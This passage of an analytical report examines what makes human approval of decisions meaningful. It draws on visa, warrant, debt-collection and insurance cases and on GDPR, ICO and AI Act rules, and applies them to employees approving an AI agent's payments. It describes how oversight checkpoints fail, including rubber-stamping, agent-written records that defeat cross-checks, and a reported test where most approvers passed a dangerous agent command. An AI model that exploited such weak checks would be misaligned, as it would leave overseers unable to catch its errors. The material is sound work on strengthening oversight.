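*Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025) shows how the Federal Court has applied the time test since the High Court's ruling. Victoria Po'oi moved from New Zealand to Australia as a small child. She lost her visa after a conviction for kidnapping and other offences, and a tribunal gave it back. On Sunday 2 June 2024 the minister, Andrew Giles, overruled the tribunal. His file on her ran to 414 pages, including 111 attachments. Below his signature, he recorded that he had spent a total of 1 hour and 40 minutes on the submission and attachments.

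Po'oi's lawyer argued that nobody could properly consider so much material in that time, and that the real decision-maker was therefore the unnamed official who had drafted the reasons. Justice McElwaine dismissed the case. The statute let the minister decide what was relevant to the national interest and did not require him to consider any particular document. Nobody had claimed that the department's summary was wrong or incomplete, so under *McQueen* the minister could rely on it and choose which attachments to read closely. The judge did not take the note of the time as a claim to have read every page. Po'oi's lawyer accepted that the minister did not have to read every word but could not say how much he did have to read, so the judge had no standard for deciding whether 100 minutes was enough.

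The minister did not testify, and this time the judge drew no conclusion from his silence. A liaison officer testified that the minister was "meticulous" about the lists of attachments that weekend. In one case he asked for the transcript of an audio recording and put the file aside until it came. In another he asked whether an attachment was the right one.

The table compares the speeds in these cases. Its last column counts only the department's submission and the draft reasons, which may be all a minister has to read after *McQueen*.

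| Case | Minutes | Pages per minute, whole file | Pages per minute, submission and draft reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao*, both files (minister lost) | at most 43 | 16 | 1.0 |
| *Chetcuti*, start after the court order (majority's finding; minister lost) | at most 11 | 12 | 1.6 |
| *Chetcuti*, start when the file arrived (minister's argument) | at most 69 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| *Po'oi* (minister won) | 100 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

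Over the whole file, Giles read about twice as fast as the trial judge in *Chetcuti* had read his attachment, but he had more than four minutes a page for the submission and draft reasons alone. The speeds in the older cases also look less extreme in the last column. A minister with 11 minutes and 18 pages could now argue that he had read all he needed to, which the minister's lawyers in *Chetcuti* expressly gave up arguing. The argument might still fail, because reading a page and a half a minute leaves little time to weigh anything. Justice McElwaine treated both older rulings as good law and distinguished them on their facts.

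### What elapsed time can prove

A short decision time is strong evidence that the person didn't think, because careful reading takes a minimum amount of time. If the finance employee needs about six minutes to check a change of bank details properly and approves one after four seconds, she has almost certainly not checked it. A long time is only weak evidence that she did, because the request may have stayed open on her screen for six minutes while she was on the phone.

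Even a very short approval time does not prove that the check was inadequate. The employee may have looked at the invoice before she opened the request, just as the minister in *Chetcuti* could have read the file before the court order. She may also know the supplier well, or the proposal may need only a glance. The company has to know what a proper check would involve before it can call four seconds too short, and Po'oi's case failed partly because her lawyer could not specify what a proper check would involve. It is easier to infer inadequate checking when professionals sign many complicated cases in a row, seconds apart.

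Time reported by the decision-maker is even weaker evidence. Giles recorded his own 1 hour and 40 minutes, and an approver filling in a similar box can enter any figure that looks respectable. The liaison officer's evidence was better, even though her examples came from other files, because a minister who was only signing would have had no reason to ask for a transcript. The error in *Chetcuti* is similar evidence for the opposite conclusion. A person's questions, corrections and missed errors can show whether they read the file, even when the time they spent on it can't.

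## Copied reasons and signing in bulk

The minister in *Carrascalao* signed his department's draft reasons without changing a word. Judges sometimes adopt a draft by one side's lawyers almost word for word, and appeal courts usually let the judgment stand. Courts are less forgiving when a manager signs off a report that someone else wrote in bad faith, or when a professional signs so many documents that she can't have looked at them.

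### Judges who adopt one side's draft

After a trial without a jury, an American judge has to state which facts he found to be true, and some judges ask the winning side's lawyers to write the first draft. This happened in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. A schoolteacher, the only woman among eight applicants for the job of city recreation director, sued for discrimination after the hiring committee chose a man. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum saying that she had won and why, and asked her lawyers to expand it into detailed findings. The city objected to their draft at length, her lawyers replied, and the judge then issued his own version. An appeals court thought this procedure justified a closer look at the evidence, and it reversed the judgment.

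The Supreme Court restored it. The justices agreed that copying is a bad habit, because lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate, and their drafts sometimes state conclusions without pointing to any evidence. But even findings that a judge copies word for word are the court's own, and an appeals court may overturn them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning the appeals court is firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. A challenger therefore has to show that a particular finding is wrong, not just who drafted it.

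The Court also gave reasons to believe this judge had thought for himself. He had set out his main findings before the lawyers began drafting, the city had answered the draft in detail, and his final text differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content. By contrast, the judge in *Cuthbertson v. Biggers Bros.* (1983, available on Justia) adopted 24 pages from the plaintiffs' lawyers and made only trivial changes to three of them.

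The Canadian case involved far more copying. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital and its staff. After a 30-day trial, the judge awarded them $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that the judge took 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his decision from their lawyers' submissions. The appeal court in British Columbia ordered a new trial because of the copying.

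In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the copying did not justify a new trial. Canadian courts presume that judges do their job honestly and impartially, much as American courts presume that officials do. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) explains that a challenger can overcome the presumption only with evidence that would lead a reasonable person who knows all the circumstances to conclude that the judge failed to think through the facts and arguments, or was not impartial and independent.

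There was some evidence that this judge had thought them through. Bennett Jones' *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* (2013) notes that he wrote some paragraphs himself, edited some of the copied text, and decided some points against the family. The Supreme Court overturned several of his findings of negligence because they were wrong, not because he had copied them.

Copying from an earlier case can be harder to defend than copying from a party's submissions, because the earlier text may not address the case at hand. Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning* cites two Canadian rulings, also from 2013, that found decisions unreasonable because they were copied from earlier tribunal decisions.

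The tolerance for copying in *Anderson* and *Cojocaru* makes sense for trials, because each judge had heard the evidence and the losing side had argued against what he copied. An approver who accepts an agent's explanation of a payment usually hasn't seen how the agent matched the invoice to the supplier, and usually hears no one argue that it chose the wrong supplier. The same amount of copying is therefore more worrying at an approval checkpoint than in a courtroom.

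### When the report itself is tainted

The judges in those two cases knew that one side had written the draft, but a manager who acts on a colleague's report may not know that the colleague has an agenda. American lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire and then takes them.

Vincent Staub, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), was a hospital technician and army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented the time he spent on reserve duty and asked a co-worker to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a written warning for leaving his work area, under a rule he said did not exist. The warning required him to report to her or her boss, Michael Korenchuk, whenever he had no patients. In April, Korenchuk told the head of human resources, Linda Buck,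 that Staub had disobeyed. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him.

Buck had nothing against reservists. When Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck discussed this with another personnel officer but never asked Mulally about it. A jury awarded Staub $57,640. The appeals court reversed because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her and so had not relied on them blindly.

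The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the employee fired or otherwise penalised, and causes that outcome. The employer is still liable if another manager uses her own judgment in making the final decision, since an injury can have more than one cause. Otherwise, the Court pointed out, an employer could protect itself by giving the power to fire to an official who knew nobody involved and asking her to read the file first. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the jury instructions, which differed from this rule, required a new trial.

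The Court refused to make it a general rule that an independent investigation clears the employer, as the hospital had argued. To be cleared, the employer has to prove that the investigation produced a reason for the firing that was unrelated to the biased report. If the investigator takes the report into account without finding that the firing was "entirely justified" apart from it, the bias can still be a cause.

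Buck's review shows why the Court asked for so much. She consulted a second source, the personnel file, but the file contained Mulally's warning. To find out whether the warning was fair, she would have had to check whether the rule existed and whether Staub had broken it.

An accounts agent can create the same problem without malice. Suppose it reads a fraudulent email, changes a supplier's bank account number in the company's records, and then proposes a payment to the new account. An employee who checks the payment against the supplier's record will find that the numbers match, because the agent wrote both. She needs a source the agent could not have changed, such as the signed contract or a telephone number the company held before the email arrived. *Staub* would not make the company liable for this, since it concerns supervisors who intend harm. But its point about causes applies to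 honest mistakes too, because rechecking material from the same source does little to separate the result from the original error.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police usually need a warrant to search a home. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect isn't there to object, so the judge is the only check on the officer, as a human approver is often the only check on an AI agent.

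De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, studied 33,465 electronic applications that Utah police made to about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Utah's system records to the second when a judge opens an application and when she decides it. The interval includes any interruptions, so it is the most time she could have spent on that screen. The table gives the results in minutes and seconds.

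| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth, under | Median | Slowest quarter, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |

Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. Officers may correct an application and resubmit it, so the 98% includes some approved after changes a judge had asked for. Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. Some of the difference may be time spent typing, because the system requires a reason for a denial, but de Figueiredo and colleagues think it also suggests that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong.

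A judge who went straight to the facts of the case could often read them properly in three minutes. The median affidavit had 979 words, which an ordinary adult would read in about four minutes, and only about half of it dealt with those facts. The rest was material such as standard wording and the officer's qualifications.

The weak link between length and review time is more worrying. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no stronger when the researchers counted only the factual passages. A few applications that judges left open for hours could hide a real relationship, and a regression that controlled for the judge, the district and the type of warrant did find one, with every 600 extra words adding about a minute. But 600 words a minute is around two and a half times normal reading speed, so even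 this result suggests that judges skimmed the longer affidavits.

The researchers tested several innocent explanations. Requests for blood tests from suspected drunk drivers are short and repetitive, and the evidence disappears as the body breaks down the alcohol. Without these requests, the median approval took 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out repeat applications added three seconds to the median, and leaving out near-duplicates reduced it slightly.

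Some individual warrants are harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, supported by nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading them all in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge approved a phone search in 39 seconds. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, so the warrant authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but did not name the owner. The mistake probably did no harm, but anyone who read the warrant would have had a good chance of spotting it.

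These examples come from a small sample. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and another 40 that judges had approved within a minute. They found several with weak grounds, but thought most approvals were justified. They could not tell how many of the 33,465 applications deserved refusal, and Utah does not keep the text of refused applications. The study therefore shows that many reviews were too quick to be thorough, but not what share of the flawed applications judges caught.

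Utah's judiciary disputes the results. It told KSL NewsRadio that the study's data contained errors the researchers had declined to correct, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). That average is compatible with a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews can raise an average a great deal. The study's own average was about nine minutes, even after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The other objections are harder to assess without the judiciary's data.

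De Figueiredo and colleagues reject the idea that the judges were pure rubber stamps, because they refused some applications. But some judges approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Judges take turns on duty, so they should receive broadly similar applications over time, and the quality of the paperwork is unlikely to explain the gap. Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on shift.

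A heavy load of warrants doesn't obviously explain the speed either. In 2019, Utah's judges received about 37 applications a day. The state has eight districts, usually with one judge on call in each, so each of those judges averaged fewer than five a day. They had other urgent decisions to make during a week on call, but far fewer than the finance employee's 600 proposals. Judges were also quick before electronic signing. A 1985 study, whose researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings, found that the median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds.

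A hurried review doesn't by itself invalidate a warrant. A defendant generally has to show that the affidavit lacked probable cause, and even then prosecutors can often use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), that good-faith rule doesn't apply if the judge wholly abandoned the judicial role. The researchers suggest that defence lawyers could cite the review times to persuade courts to defer less to the judge who approved the search, but they expect the result to depend on probable cause.

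### Lawyers who sign debt claims

Courts have given speed and volume more weight in debt collection cases, where the signature itself can be unlawful. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. People take such a letter more seriously because they assume a lawyer has looked at their case and may be ready to sue.

Christ Clomon, the plaintiff in *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), had received letters about a magazine debt of $9.42. They carried the printed signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for the collection agency, which sent about a million letters a year under his name. Jackson had approved the standard text, but he had not seen Clomon's file or the letters that went to her. A federal appeals court in New York held that the letters were misleading, because his signature implied that he had formed an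 opinion about her debt. It upheld an award of $1,000 against him. Later courts turned the ruling into a requirement that the lawyer be "meaningfully involved" in the case.

*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014) extended the requirement to a lawsuit. The law firm used software and non-lawyer staff to prepare claims from its clients' data, and a lawyer checked each claim on a screen before the firm filed it. The firm's computer records showed that he had spent about four seconds on the claim against Daniel Bock, one of 673 he handled that day. The firm said its earlier checks had made a longer look unnecessary. A federal judge in New Jersey accepted that a lawyer can use computers and assistants, but held that the lawyer who signs must still review the claim and have grounds to believe it is sound. The judge saw no need to set a minimum time, because four seconds was plainly too little.

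In 2016 an appeals court set the ruling aside without saying whether four seconds was enough. The Supreme Court had just tightened the rules on what harm a person must suffer before suing in federal court, and the appeals court wanted the trial judge to consider whether Bock met them. In 2017 the trial judge held that he did. *Bock* therefore shows how a judge may treat such evidence, but it does not bind other courts.

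In these cases, unlike the warrant cases, the court doesn't have to ask whether the debt was genuine, because the wrong lies in what the signature leads the recipient to believe. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same New York appeals court found nothing misleading in a law firm's letter that clearly said no lawyer had reviewed the account. A company that uses AI agents could face a similar problem under other laws. If it tells customers or regulators that a person reviews every payment, but its logs show approvals four seconds apart, the statement may be false even if every payment was correct.

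### Insurance denials in batches

The litigation over Cigna, a large American health insurer, also depends on what the company had promised. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. When the two don't match an approved pair, the system passes the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They signed in batches without opening patient files, and one former company doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

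Cigna replied that the system covers only certain common, low-cost procedures, speeds up payment, and runs after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. That reduces the harm, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They relied partly on their insurance plans, which said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit but let others continue. He reasoned that if an algorithm had in effect made the decisions, as the patients alleged, that would conflict with the wording of the plans. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how long Cigna's doctors spent on an insurance claim or whether they exercised any judgment.

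The 1.2 seconds is an average, calculated by dividing the total time by the number of claims. When a doctor signs 50 denials with one click, no claim has its own decision time, so the average can't show whether the doctor glanced at each one or examined three and ignored the rest. But at that average, a batch of 50 takes one minute in total, so no single claim could have had more than that.

### What the signer changed

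The table compares the facts in these cases. It leaves out the Utah study because no court has ruled on those reviews as a group.

| Case | Time or volume | What the signer looked at | What the signer changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Two-day trial | The evidence and both sides' arguments | Much of the draft's content and order | Findings stood |
| *Cojocaru* | 30-day trial | The evidence and both sides' arguments | Some wording; rejected some of the family's points | Copying did not require a new trial |
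| *Staub* | One firing | The personnel file, but not whether the warning in it was fair | Nothing after the complaint | Employer could be liable |
| *Clomon* | About a million letters a year | Only the standard text | Nothing in individual letters | Lawyer liable |
| *Bock* | About four seconds; 673 claims that day | The claim on a screen | Nothing known | Firm liable, at trial level |
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average, in batches (reported) | No patient files (reported) | Not established | Part of the lawsuit continued |

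Looking at the right material mattered more than opening a file. Buck opened one, but that didn't protect the hospital, while Jackson's failure to open any was central to the case against him. Large numbers seem to have mattered mainly because they explained the short review times. Handling 673 claims in a day isn't unlawful in itself, but it makes the four seconds hard to dismiss as an exception or an error in the log.

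Changes and refusals helped show that the people who signed had thought about what they were signing. The judge in *Cojocaru* copied 87% of his paragraphs, but his edits and the points he decided against the family were evidence that he had considered the rest. Refusals are weaker evidence when they are rare and easy. The finance employee might refuse every payment with a missing invoice number and read nothing else, and her record would still include refusals.

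When an approver signs off on sixty supplier payments as a batch, the log shows only one approval time. But if she opened one invoice, found that the amount was wrong and removed that payment before approving the rest, the company knows that she checked at least that one.

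## What counts as meaningful human involvement: legal rules and a combined test

Several newer laws give people rights when a machine makes an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or keep their job. A company can avoid many of the resulting duties by having a person make the decision, so lawmakers and regulators have had to spell out what that person must do beyond token approval.

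These laws protect individuals, so they could apply when an agent closes a self-employed courier's account, but usually not when it pays a supplier. They are also useful for designing checkpoints they don't cover, because they contain the most detailed official accounts of what a human reviewer needs.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, treats the article as a ban with three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises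 it, or the person explicitly consents. The company must then provide safeguards, such as letting the person ask for a human to step in.

According to the Working Party, a company can't escape the ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click a button. If someone routinely applies machine-generated results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how far a human was involved and at what stage.

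The Working Party accepts that people can't review everything. Its example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to sift them. That employer has to rely on one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards, and can't claim that a recruiter decided each case.

A human decision at the end may not be enough if an earlier machine output has already determined the outcome. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied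 on the German court's account that, in practice, lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. A paper of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal) concludes that a decision can count as automated even when a person takes the final step.

A lender can agree with a score without depending on it. Its staff might check every applicant's income and debts and find that the score was nearly always right. The judges in the SCHUFA case took the German court's description as given, so they didn't have to work out how to tell such a lender from one whose staff just look at the number.

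### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to look more closely at what reviewers did. In April 2023 it ruled on three linked cases involving drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to see the data and reasoning behind those decisions. They had stronger rights to an explanation if the decisions were solely automated.

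Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers to hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on that conversation. Uber also never made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, according to a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database. The lower court had accepted the human review, but the appeal judges treated the decisions as solely automated, Fountain Court Chambers reports. Across the linked cases, they also classed other processes as automated decisions, including fraud scores and the assignment of rides.

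In the visa cases, the person challenging the decision had to prove that the minister had not thought about it. But under the GDPR, a company must demonstrate that it complies, so Uber's lack of evidence counted against it. A company whose approval log holds only names and times would have the same problem.

The court ordered Uber to provide information but did not order it to restore the accounts. In October 2023, a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*).

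The Dutch data protection authority has since imposed a far larger penalty on Uber. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports a fine of €824,990,000 for blocking drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Amsterdam court would not have accepted a policy alone, because it asked what the reviewers had done.

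### Britain, California and the AI Act

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. They also loosen the old ban by letting companies automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records.

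The Act does not define "meaningful", but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
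- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because the designers finish their work before anyone knows the individual case.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) called it the clearest signal of the ICO's thinking. Courts will have to take the later code of practice into account. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for regulations that define "meaningful".

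The ICO is less demanding than some other regulators about what information a reviewer considers. One of its examples of meaningful involvement is a manager who warns an employee for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. But if the clock runs ten minutes fast, a manager who looks only at its data won't find out. Under the Dutch authority's final guidance, reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

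California's privacy agency also expects reviewers to look beyond the machine's output. Its rules, adopted in July 2025, apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions about consumers. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a business stays outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

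Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to be designed for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

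Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Parliament and governments agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once it applies, a maker could probably comply by providing a clear screen and a stop button, even if the person overseeing the system never uses the button.

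Neither California's three requirements nor the ICO's five criteria cover how much time the reviewer has. The omission is odd, since a reviewer with only four seconds can't use their training, their full authority or the complete file.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

Sterz and colleagues (2024) suggest four conditions that depend less on formal powers. The human overseer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system when that is right, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, adopts these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

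Two of the EDPS's examples show why a formal power to intervene is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the power to change the result, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, employees were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices. Their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees sent them without proper review.

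Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.

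Littler, a law firm that advises employers, tells them they can take a hiring tool entirely out of California's rules by adding meaningful human involvement. This is fair to job applicants if the reviewer really makes the decision, but if she only appears to, they lose the protection of the rules and get nothing in return. The California Privacy Protection Agency also dropped a proposal that would have required companies, in their risk assessments, to evaluate the need for human involvement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

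Regulators share some of Green's concern. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that focusing on the reviewer can hide the fact that the decision itself is unethical. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

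Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. This suggests that his objection is strongest against untested oversight. For example, a finance director might refuse to let the accounts agent run unsupervised if it makes six bad payments a day, but accept it if an employee must approve each payment. If the employee catches 13% of the bad payments, about five of the six still go through, so the checkpoint has done more to get the agent accepted than to stop its errors.

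### Five conditions for a real approval

The court cases, the regulations and the research can be combined into one test. An approval is more than a rubber stamp if the approver:

1. can stop the action
2. has the material facts from more than the agent's word
3. has enough time and skill
4. reaches a view of their own on this case
5. would have refused if the proposal had been bad.

The table lists evidence that a company could look for.

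| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop the action | Refused payments stayed refused, and nobody suffered for refusing them | Someone reinstated them, or managers discourage refusals |
| Has independent facts | The approver opened the invoice or contract, or called the supplier | The approver saw only the agent's summary, or records that the agent could change |
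| Has time and skill | The workload fits the time a proper check takes, and the approver knows what a suspicious proposal looks like | The queue allows 48 seconds for a six-minute check |
| Reaches an own view | Questions, corrections or reasons that fit only this case | The same reasons on every case, or obvious mistakes left in place |
| Would refuse a bad proposal | The approver has refused bad proposals, including planted ones | The approver let similar ones through |

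Nearly every legal test includes the power to stop the action, and the acting chair in the humanities-grants case lost because he didn't have it. The need for independent facts comes partly from California's rules and partly from *Staub*, where the manager checked a complaint against a file that contained the complainer's own warning. The idea that the reviewer should form a view on the particular case comes from Australian courts.

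The list leaves out "fitting intentions" because a company can't observe them directly. It can check whether refusing makes it harder for approvers to meet its targets, which affects whether they are free to stop an action. It can also check whether approvers refuse bad proposals, and those who don't care about errors will probably do badly at that.

The last condition matters most in a safety check, and the laws address it least. An approver could meet the other four and still miss a skilful forgery. Even a careful approver won't catch every bad proposal, so a company has to decide which kinds it expects the approver to catch. Suppose five of the day's six bad payments are duplicate invoices for $200 each, and the sixth sends $50,000 to a fraudster. An approver who catches only the duplicates has a catch rate of 83% but has stopped about 2% of the money.

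### Four hard cases

The speed and correctness of an approval reveal little about whether the human involvement was meaningful, since most proposals deserve approval and some need only a glance. An experienced employee can rightly approve the monthly bill from the office cleaners in five seconds. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

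Her other approvals are better evidence. If she slows down and calls the supplier when an account number has changed, her five-second approval for the cleaners probably reflects experience. If she takes five seconds over everything, she probably fails the test, even if she knows the suppliers well.

Another reviewer agrees with the agent 99% of the time, and the agent is right 99% of the time. These matching figures don't show that the reviewer is catching the agent's errors. If the agent makes 600 proposals a day and six are bad, a perfect reviewer would refuse those six. Someone who refused six at random would also agree with the agent 99% of the time, but would catch a bad payment only about once every 17 days.

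The company can tell the perfect reviewer from the random one by checking what each refused. After a month, each would have refused about 126 proposals. All of the perfect reviewer's refusals would be bad proposals, compared with only one or two of the random reviewer's. But checking refusals can't reveal what a reviewer missed. A reviewer who refuses only obvious duplicates will have made no wrong refusals, even if they approve every fraudulent payment. The Dutch authority's draft guidance suggests counting how often reviewers reject an algorithm's result, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The authority offers this only as a starting point, which seems right.

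Batch approval is harder to classify, because one click can cover both real decisions and rubber stamps. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which recruitment software rates job candidates red, amber or green. A manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score. The same hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions.

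An approver who opens ten of sixty payments before approving them all has likewise decided on only ten. The ICO would not accept this for decisions about people. How well it catches errors depends on how they occur. If one of the sixty payments is bad and she picks her ten at random, she has a one-in-six chance of finding it. If the agent has made the same mistake in ten of them, her chance of finding at least one is about 86%. Opening a sample is therefore a reasonable way to notice a mistake the agent makes repeatedly, but it is unlikely to stop a single fraud.

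Finally, an approver may have full formal authority but lose part of her bonus if payments go out late. Whether she fails the test depends on the size of the penalty and on what she has to do to avoid it. A target of 80 proposals in an eight-hour day gives her the six minutes she needs for each, but a target of 300 gives her only 96 seconds, so she can meet it only by skipping checks.

An approver may also be penalized only when she refuses. If approving takes one click, while refusing means writing an explanation and missing her target, she has a reason to approve whenever she is unsure. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and a formal right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. A company that punishes delay but wants a real check could pause the time limit whenever an approver asks a question.

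### Why a legal pass is not enough

Courts and regulators developed these tests to settle whether an official used a power properly, or whether someone has rights against a machine's decision. An approver can satisfy them and still miss most errors. Under *McQueen*, a minister may decide from an accurate summary without reading the file, and the decision is valid even if a document he didn't open would have changed his mind.

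Courts presume in favour of officials and leave the challenger to prove otherwise. This is also a bad starting point for a checkpoint that exists because someone expects the agent to make mistakes. Uber had to produce evidence about its reviewers, but even then the court considered whether they had a real part in the decisions, not how many wrongful suspensions they prevented.

Courts also review only the decisions that somebody contests. A driver who loses his income has a reason to sue. But a fraudster has no reason to report a payment he received, and a supplier who gets paid twice may keep quiet, so the errors that cost a company most may never produce a complaint. When a case does reach court, a judge can quash a visa decision and the minister can decide again, but quashing the approval of a payment won't bring back money that has left the country.

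An effective check can also fail the legal tests. Software that blocks every payment to a changed account until the supplier confirms it by telephone might catch more fraud than the finance employee, but it can't satisfy a law or contract that requires a person's approval. A company may therefore need a named person to authorise the payment and a separate control to catch the fraud. Similarly, a lending model that refuses applications on its own makes solely automated decisions under the GDPR, however accurate it is.

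Whoever wants to rely on that control should have to show that it works. Until the finance director has evidence that the employee refuses bad payments, he should set the agent's spending limits as if she approved every payment.

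## Why people approve actions they should refuse

The finance director could plant bad payments among the real ones to find out how many the employee would refuse. Anthropic ran this kind of test on 1,053 people approving the actions of its coding agent, and 86% let a dangerous command through.

### One dangerous command in each session

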